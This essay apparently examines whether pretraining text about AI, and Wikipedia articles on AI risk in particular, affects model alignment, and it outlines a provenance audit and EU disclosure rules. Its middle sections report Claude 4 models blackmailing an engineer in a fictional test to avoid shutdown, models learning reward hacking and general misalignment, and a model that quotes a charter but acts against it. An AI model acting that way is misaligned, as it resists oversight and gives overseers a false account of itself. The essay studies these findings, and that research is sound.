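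The researchers also tried 881 million tokens of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These had far less effect than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest that this is because novels are mostly plot and scenery, or because a small model can't generalize from a pleasant companion to a decision about its own shutdown. A text's subject, and how much of the text is about that subject, may therefore matter more than how warmly it describes AI.

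### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, which closely followed Olmo 3's but left out reinforcement learning. After this training, the model with added alignment documents still made misaligned choices far less often than the unfiltered model. On the Article questions, the rates were 9 and 34 percent when the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 13 and 35 percent without that instruction.

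Fairly simple post-training shrank the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14 percentage points to 6. This partly supports the AI Futures Project's view, since it removed more than half, but not all, of the effect of ordinary text about AI.

Surprisingly, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI did better after post-training than both the filtered and the unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has clearly learned what it is, which would fit other research on toxic text. If so, an article that describes in detail how AI could go wrong might make post-training more effective.

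Timing complicates this explanation. The researchers also tried adding about 500 million tokens of the misalignment documents only near the end of training. Misaligned choices on the Article questions rose to 67 percent when they added the documents in midtraining, and to 74 percent when the documents made up half the text in a short extra stage after it. Post-training reduced both figures to about 42 or 43 percent, still well above the unfiltered model's 34 percent. A tenth as much text therefore did more harm than the full amount spread throughout training.

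The researchers don't have a clear explanation for this. They trained each model only once because training cost about $35,000 per model, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Their error margins cover changes in the wording and order of the questions, but not variation between training runs of the same model.

Other parts of the training recipe can matter just as much. Given the same instruction, an Olmo 2 model of similar size, trained without added alignment documents, made misaligned choices on only 8 percent of the Article questions, slightly fewer than the model trained with them. The rate of misaligned choices therefore doesn't show whether a model was trained on flattering text about AI or on too much text about its dangers.

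The experiment measured choices and personality traits, not opinions about AI risk. A model that became less likely to choose deception might still tell a user that AI will probably deceive people. The added documents hardly affected general traits such as openness, and post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as narcissism.

### Evidence from Claude

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude's safety training rather than reward for bad behavior during training. The safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when the model had to act on its own with email and other tools, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

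They tested this by training base models, before any post-training, on fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on just 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

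Fiction worked for Kutasov and colleagues, although it had failed for Tice and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues used more capable models, and many of their stories described the character's reasoning and feelings as well as its actions. They say they don't know which features of the stories were necessary.

Another of their results suggests that text about AI is not the key ingredient, and that a model's behavior can change a great deal without any new description of how AIs behave. They trained Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. This worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The AI faces no dilemma in these conversations, so the model seems to have learned something about ethics that it applied to its own conduct.

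The researchers also found that, after training on the documents, the model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A model can thus learn what a text says about Claude without fully adopting it as a description of itself. A wiki article about a named model could have the same limited effect, even on that model.

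### How easily later training overrides documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how long the effects of such documents last. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. It can follow a charter of fairness rules that ignore cost, or choose the cheapest crew. The experiment had three main steps:

1. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter.
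2. After general training as an assistant, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.
3. They tested it on cases where the two led to different choices.

The model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, so the documents determined how it interpreted ambiguous examples. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the lowest price over the charter, the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time.

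In conversation, however, the two versions of the model were nearly indistinguishable. Both knew the charter and said they preferred following rules to making a profit. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning on a smaller model that reasons in writing before it answers, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then chose the cheapest crew. This is the clearest evidence that a model can act against what it says about itself, so an auditor who only interviewed such a model would wrongly conclude that the documents had worked.

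Documents also had less influence when they described a rule without examples of an AI following it. An encyclopedia mostly describes things, so this is a reason to expect a wiki article to affect a model's conduct less than the documents in these experiments did. Model size may also matter, since the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, behaved the same after any dose of up to 50 million tokens.

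Findings differ on whether such effects survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that theirs did. Baines and colleagues cite work at OpenAI by Tomek Korbak and others in which the effects tended to disappear when the developers trained the model to reason. The two results may be compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior, which their documents also encouraged. Training that rewards only correct answers to math problems does not reinforce that behavior.

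Findings also conflict on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one kind of bad behavior begins to behave badly in general. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes an Anthropic study in which learning to reward hack had this effect, and documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being a bad AI prevented it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 200 million tokens with a similar message gave no protection. Tice and colleagues also found that all four of their models, including the one with added alignment documents, became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

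Even developers who control every stage of training find a model's character hard to shape. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Wiki editors have far less control, since they can't choose when a model trains on their text or what it trains on next.

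### Wiki text compared with all text about AI

Suppose that Wikipedia has a hundred articles on AI and its risks, each 10,000 tokens long, and that a model trains on them three times. They supply

100 × 10,000 × 3 = 3,000,000 tokens

which is about 1,800 times less than the 5.5 billion that Tice and colleagues added. It is also about 170 times less than the 500 million that they used late in training. An editor who wrote 60 percent of just one of these articles would supply 18,000 tokens, roughly 300,000 times less than the 5.5 billion.

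Kutasov and colleagues needed the same amount of text, three million tokens of advice conversations, to improve Claude's behavior. But they wrote those conversations for that purpose and used them in concentrated form at the end of training.

The more important comparison is with other writing about AI. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3 percent of their pretraining data, or about 46.5 billion tokens. The hundred articles, at three million tokens, would be about one part in 15,500 of that. The filter overcounts text about AI because the researchers designed it to miss as little as possible. It removed any document that contained a term such as "large language models" or the name of an AI company, as well as documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". One flagged document was a podcast transcript that mostly promoted a free networking course. If only a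 tenth of the flagged text concerned AI, the hundred articles would still be less than a thousandth of that tenth.

In a modern corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same percentage would come to 1.4 trillion tokens, and the articles would make up about two millionths of those. But if only one token in 100,000 in the corpus concerned AI risk, the articles would supply 2 percent of the tokens on that subject. That might be enough to influence how a model summarizes the debate, but it is unlikely to determine how the model expects AIs to behave, which it can also learn from novels, films, news and the technical literature.

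Developers could increase the articles' share of training data by turning them into practice material. The SYNTH dataset supplied about 2 million training tokens per source article for the model Soofi S. At that rate, a hundred articles would yield about 200 million tokens, similar to the amount Baines and colleagues used to instill the charter. But those tokens would be a tiny part of Soofi S's training data, and SYNTH may not include any articles about AI risk.

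The content of the articles matters too. The documents that worked for Tice and colleagues showed an AI weighing a decision and explained its choice, but Wikipedia's articles on AI risk mostly report what people think. In the article on existential risk, the sentence about Anthropic's 2025 tests comes closest to those documents, but it omits that the models broke laws only in simulations.

A future Claude model that learned that sentence might tell users that models like it break laws to survive. But Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in their version of these tests, so that answer would be out of date for newer models. Post-training might correct the answer, or it might leave a model that behaves well but describes its behavior inaccurately.

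A model could learn a slanted view even from a balanced article. Baines and colleagues cite research by Harry Mayne and others in which models failed to learn negations from documents. Wikipedia often presents a claim about AI and then reports that critics reject it, and a model might learn the claim better than the rejection. Nobody seems to have tested this with wiki articles.

No published experiment appears to have varied wiki text on AI risk while keeping the rest of the training data the same. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from every kind of web page. Brazilek and colleagues used real wiki edits, but on animal welfare, and the other researchers used documents written for their experiments. None of these studies measured the probability a model gives for an AI catastrophe, which is where a slanted wiki article would be most likely to have an effect.

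The evidence gives little support for cutting warnings about AI from Wikipedia to make models safer. Removing nearly all text about AI from the corpus reduced misaligned choices by only 6 percentage points after post-training, and a hundred articles are a tiny fraction of that text. Adding examples of AIs that behave well reduced misaligned choices much more, even with all the warnings left in. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they too discuss what could go wrong.

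## How an audit could trace an answer back to an editor

A provenance audit traces a model's answer to training text, then traces that text to its source and editor. Tools exist for each part, but nobody appears to have combined them for an article on AI risk. An auditor with access to the training data could do so in six steps.

| Step | Input | Output | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the article version in the corpus | Corpus text and page history | One revision and its date | Mirror sites may have supplied other versions |
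| 2. Credit its words to editors | All revisions up to that one | Each editor's share of the text | One person may use two accounts |
| 3. Score the slant | Passages without names, and a stated reference | The lean of each editor's passages | Coders may disagree or share a bias |
| 4. Find the passages and their copies | Passages and a searchable corpus | A list of matching documents | Search misses paraphrases and translations |
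| 5. Estimate which passages affect the answers | Model, passages and questions | A ranking of passages | The ranking may reflect subject matter or noise |
| 6. Retrain with the passages removed or replaced | Training recipe and altered text | The difference in answers | Training runs also differ by chance |

Only the sixth step tests whether the editor's text changed the answers. The other steps identify which text to remove and check whether it was slanted.

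### From the training copy to a slant score

An audit should start from the copy in the corpus, because the live article may have changed since. If that copy lacks a revision number, the auditor can run the developer's extraction program on the revisions from just before the dump, compare the results with the copy, and choose the closest. Running the program first keeps missing footnotes from counting as differences.

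WikiWho can then attribute the words in that revision to the editors who wrote them. The auditor should leave out citations and anything else that never reached the corpus.

For the third step, coders should see the dominant editor's passages mixed with other people's, without names or dates. The auditor should choose the reference before scoring starts, to avoid picking the one that gives the most striking result. Even careful readers will make mistakes. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people identified the biased word in an edit only 37 percent of the time.

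Raw agreement between coders can also mislead. If two coders each call 90 percent of passages neutral, they will agree on 82 percent by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coders who agree on 91 percent of passages would then score only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### Searching trillions of words

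Reading through a whole corpus for every passage would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, solved this with a suffix array, which works like an alphabetical index of every position in the text. Take the six-word corpus "AI may help AI may harm." The program lists the text that starts at each word and runs to the end, then sorts the list:

1. AI may harm
2. AI may help AI may harm
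3. harm
4. help AI may harm
5. may harm
6. may help AI may harm

Every occurrence of a phrase is now in one unbroken block. To count "AI may", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, which gives a count of two. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so finding either end of the block takes about 41 steps even in a list of 1.4 trillion entries. The real index stores positions instead of copying the text.

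Infini-gram needs 7 bytes of storage per token and can count how often a phrase of any length appears in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus in under 20 milliseconds on average. Its developers put several open corpora online for anyone to search, including Dolma, the source of Olmo 3's Wikipedia text.

For larger collections, *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed index 44 percent the size of the text, but searches take seconds instead of milliseconds. Indexing 46 terabytes of text, including three web crawls from early 2025, took 50 days on one machine.

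To find partial copies, an auditor could borrow a standard test that Xu and colleagues applied. The program cuts a passage into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculates

η = strings found in the corpus / all strings in the passage

A passage counts as clean if η is below 20 percent and as contaminated if η is 80 percent or more. A mirror page with a few changed words would still score highly. But the matching strings may come from different documents, so the auditor has to retrieve those documents to check whether any of them is a copy.

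Researchers checked whether test questions had leaked into web crawls. The worst case was SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia paragraphs, with a contamination rate of up to 40 percent. This suggests that an auditor looking for a wiki passage should search the web data as well as the corpus's Wikipedia file.

### What a verbatim match can show

An auditor can also start from a model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that compares answers from Olmo models with their full training data. For the largest Olmo 2 model, this is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works as follows:

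1. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear verbatim in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the runs least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their tokens are. For a 458-token answer, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and excerpts that come from the same document.
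5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds. Many results include the web address of the original page, so an auditor could quickly see whether a phrase appears on Wikipedia, on a mirror or in a newspaper.

The tool's developers warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. One reason is that short matches are common. Liu, Min and colleagues compared ordinary human writing with a separate corpus of 360 billion tokens and found that the text leading up to a typical point matched the corpus for about six tokens. A model could easily produce six words of a Wikipedia article without having learned them there.

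Longer matches are stronger evidence that the wording came from the training data, but not that it came from Wikipedia. If an editor quoted a sentence from a famous open letter, the model might have learned it from one of many other pages. The tool shows at most ten documents per run, which may not include the Wikipedia article.

A missing match also proves little, because a model can learn a claim and express it in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this with computer code. When the researchers renamed variables, OLMoTrace still did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. Paraphrasing a wiki passage would have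 the same effect.

### Removing the passages and retraining

Attribution methods such as TrackStar and MAGIC can narrow the list of passages to test, but their rankings are uncertain. Chang and colleagues found that, in larger models, there is more overlap between the passages that influence the model and those that state the relevant fact. Results from a very small model may therefore understate the link between an article and an answer in a large one.

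The main experiment needs at least three versions of the training data:

- **Original:** the data as the developer used it.
- **Removed:** the same data without the dominant editor's passages and their known copies.
- **Replaced:** the same data with those passages rewritten to match the stated reference, keeping the length and the main facts the same.

Comparing the original with the version where the editor's text is replaced tests the effect of slant, while comparing it with the version where that text is removed also tests the effect of losing information about the subject. If the answers change after removal but not after replacement, the model learned about the subject from the editor's text without picking up a slant.

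The auditor should then give all the models identical post-training and ask them the same questions, recording the probabilities they assign to different answers as well as the answers themselves. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of Olmo 2, found that a test of the models' internal activity scored 84 percent on rare facts, while the models' own answers scored only 54 percent. The gap was smaller in larger models, but it means a passage may leave a trace in a model that doesn't show in its answers.

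### How many answers are enough

Suppose that the original model calls an AI catastrophe likely in 50 percent of its answers, and the model with replaced passages does so in 45 percent. The number of independent answers needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.45 and 0.50, n is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers from each model. Distinguishing 49 percent from 50 percent would take about 39,200 answers from each, and a single article might well shift the rate by one percentage point or less.

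Rewording a question doesn't produce an independent answer, because a model that gives one answer to "Could AI wipe out humanity?" will probably give a similar one to "Might AI cause human extinction?" If the auditor asks each question in m wordings, and the answers to different wordings have a correlation of ρ, the required number of answers grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 wordings of each question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the auditor would need about 16,400 answers per model, from roughly 820 questions. Adding more wordings would hardly reduce the number of questions. At that correlation, the answers to one question never provide more information than two independent answers would, so the auditor would always need at least 780 questions.

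An auditor would struggle to write 780 distinct questions about one article. Asking both models the same questions helps, because the auditor can compare their answers question by question. With an open model, the auditor can also measure the probability of each answer, which gives more information than a yes or no.

Even a perfect set of questions would not account for the variation between training runs. Suppose the rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs that use identical data but different random seeds. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of about 4.2 points, almost as large as the effect in the example. Five runs of each version would reduce the standard error to about 1.9 points.

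### A sketch for one article and Olmo 3

An auditor studying the article on existential risk from AI with the smaller Olmo 3 model would first check whether the developers used the article's March 2023 text in pretraining, since about a third of the encyclopedia and textbook pages contributed nothing to it. If they didn't, the article could have reached the model only through copies, quotations and the practice questions that the developers generated from Wikipedia.

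Suppose the training data includes the article, and the top editor wrote 4,000 of its 10,000 tokens. Coders find that this editor's passages lean 15 points toward alarm compared with a broad sample of reliable publications, while everyone else's lean 3 points. A search finds 30 copies of the editor's passages on other websites. The auditor also searches the practice questions for distinctive names and dates from the article, because the questions' wording will differ from the article's.

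Repeating all of pretraining for three versions with five seeds each would take 15 runs of 5.9 trillion tokens. An audit could use less compute by starting from the model at the end of pretraining and repeating only the next stage, which Ettinger and colleagues ran on 100 billion tokens. Fifteen such runs would use 1.5 trillion tokens, about a quarter of one pretraining run.

This shortcut can show how much text is needed to change the answers, but it can't undo what the model learned from the article during pretraining. The auditor could add the slanted passages to some runs and the balanced ones to others, in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 copies. A thousand copies would come to 4 million tokens, or 0.004 percent of the stage.

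If the answers changed only at 1,000 copies, the 30 copies in the real corpus would probably be too few to matter, especially as text tends to have more effect late in training. If they changed at 10 copies, a full pretraining experiment might be worth the cost. Either result would apply only to this article and model, and a larger model might learn from fewer copies.

### A natural experiment for closed models

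Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model or search its training data. They can instead compare successive models from the same company, where one predates a major rewrite of a Wikipedia article and the next came after it. Articles that barely changed over the same period serve as controls, because a new model may answer every question differently for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia. The estimated effect is

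effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where T is the rate of some answer on the rewritten subject, C is the average rate on the control subjects, and 1 and 2 are the older and newer models. If alarmed answers fell from 50 to 42 percent on the rewritten subject and from 48 to 45 percent on the controls, the estimate would be −5 points. The calculation now involves four uncertain rates instead of two, so each needs about twice as many answers, or roughly 3,100.

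The researcher should turn off web search, write the questions before seeing any answers, and use the same questions for both models. The choice of questions can affect the results. In *LUMOS*, the largest model that Ye and colleagues tested correctly answered over 80 percent of multiple-choice questions about its training text, compared with about 44 percent of those about later events. But the team had discarded every later question that any of the models had answered correctly in an open-ended form, to keep out anything the models might already have known. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the team chose the questions.

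The method assumes that, without the rewrite, answers on the rewritten subject would have changed as much as answers on the controls. Comparing two models from before the rewrite would help check this. If answers on the rewritten subject and on the controls changed by different amounts between those models, the controls would be unsuitable.

News coverage is harder to rule out as a source. The LessWrong article improved after TracingWoodgrains published a long account of its editing, so a later model could have learned from that account, or from the discussion it set off, without training on the new Wikipedia text. A better case would be a rewrite that nobody outside Wikipedia noticed, perhaps one that followed a dominant editor's retirement. The strongest evidence would be an unusual error that appeared only in the new version and that only the newer model repeated.

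A result of no change would also be ambiguous, since the company may have kept using an old copy of Wikipedia.

### What developers must disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The most useful item for a natural experiment is the month in which the developer last collected data. Developers must also describe any earlier model that the new one modifies. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI states that neither model modifies an earlier one. An audit could therefore compare them as separate models, although they may differ in many ways besides their data.

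The summaries identify scraped web content only by domain. A developer that collects pages from the web must list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content, in the form "example.com". Wikipedia would appear as "wikipedia.org", which covers every language edition and every talk page. An auditor couldn't tell whether the developer had used the English or the Croatian edition, let alone a particular version of one article.

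A developer that uses a ready-made copy of Wikipedia may not have to name it. The template requires names only for public datasets that exceed 3 percent of the public data of that type used in training. Wikipedia was 0.2 percent or less of several recent corpora, so a general description might be enough. If the copy came inside a larger collection such as Dolma, the developer could name only the collection. The template also doesn't require the exact mixture of sources. Its section on machine-generated text excludes the use of AI to clean data, and that exclusion might cover rewriting articles for clarity.

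Compliance began slowly. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They graded the documents on 242 points. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Microsoft's document got a D and an F.

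The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That month, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported much better coverage, though the researchers had found some of the summaries only by accident. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24. However, enforcement won't give auditors the information they lack, because the office does not check whether a developer used a particular work.

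Developers could help auditors a lot by publishing the revision number of each Wikipedia article they used, how many times they trained on it, and whether they kept the citations. A list of ten-digit revision numbers for seven million articles would take up about 70 megabytes and reveal very little about the rest of the training data.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to keep citations and dispute notices in the training text, since a short marker after a disputed sentence adds only a few tokens. But editors add notices only where someone has objected, so an article that one person controls unopposed may have none. A dominant editor can also add notices to other people's sentences. And nobody has shown that training on these notices would make a model more cautious about the claims they mark.

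Developers could also sample several versions of each article. If a model is trained on Wikipedia three times, each pass could use a copy from a different date. A sentence that was on the page 30 percent of the time would appear in about 30 percent of the copies on average, instead of in all or none. This would reduce the effect of an edit war, but not the effect of an editor who controlled the article throughout. It would also bring back mistakes and poor sources that editors had since removed.

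Other language editions offer more independent accounts. Johnson and colleagues note that each community decides for itself how to cover a subject, although some have far fewer editors and sources than others. Because models transfer little of what they learn from one language to another, developers would have to translate the articles, which costs money and can introduce errors. A few people can also take control of a small edition more easily.

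Reweighting would mean showing the model fewer copies of articles in which one editor wrote most of the text. This could penalize a careful expert who wrote the only good article on an obscure subject, leaving the model to learn about it from press releases. An editor could also avoid the penalty by using a second account. Halving an article's share of the training data from two billionths to one billionth would probably change nothing. Limiting how much practice material a developer generates from any one article would make more difference.

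Another option is Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service for companies that use Wikipedia on a large scale. It supplies articles with credibility data, such as an estimate of how likely other editors are to revert a change. These data help keep out vandalism but could be poor at detecting slant, because an experienced editor whom nobody challenges would look very reliable. Developers would need to combine them with a measure of editor concentration.

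Of these, keeping notices and citations is the best place to start, because it takes little work and wouldn't punish good editors. If an audit finds a slanted article, other editors can also correct it on Wikipedia.

### Protecting editors

Naming an editor as the source of a chatbot's alarming or dismissive answers about AI risk could expose a volunteer to harassment. The claim might also be wrong, because every step of the audit can introduce errors. If harassment drove editors away from contested articles, those who remained would account for more of the text, making the concentration problem worse.

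Labels such as "Editor A" only weakly protect an editor's identity. Page histories are public, so anyone who knows the article and the revision can run WikiWho and find the account. Searchable training data adds to the risk, and OLMoTrace's developers acknowledge that their tool could make personal information easier to find.

Brazilek and colleagues attributed the animal-welfare edits to a group rather than to individual volunteers. An auditor of AI risk articles could similarly combine results from several articles and report the top editor's share without identifying the account. Other researchers would need the revision numbers to check the work, so the auditor could share them privately with people who agree not to publish names.

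An editor's identity sometimes matters, such as when an AI company's employee secretly edits an article about the company's own safety record. The auditor could then report the evidence privately to Wikipedia's administrators, who can investigate without publishing the person's name.
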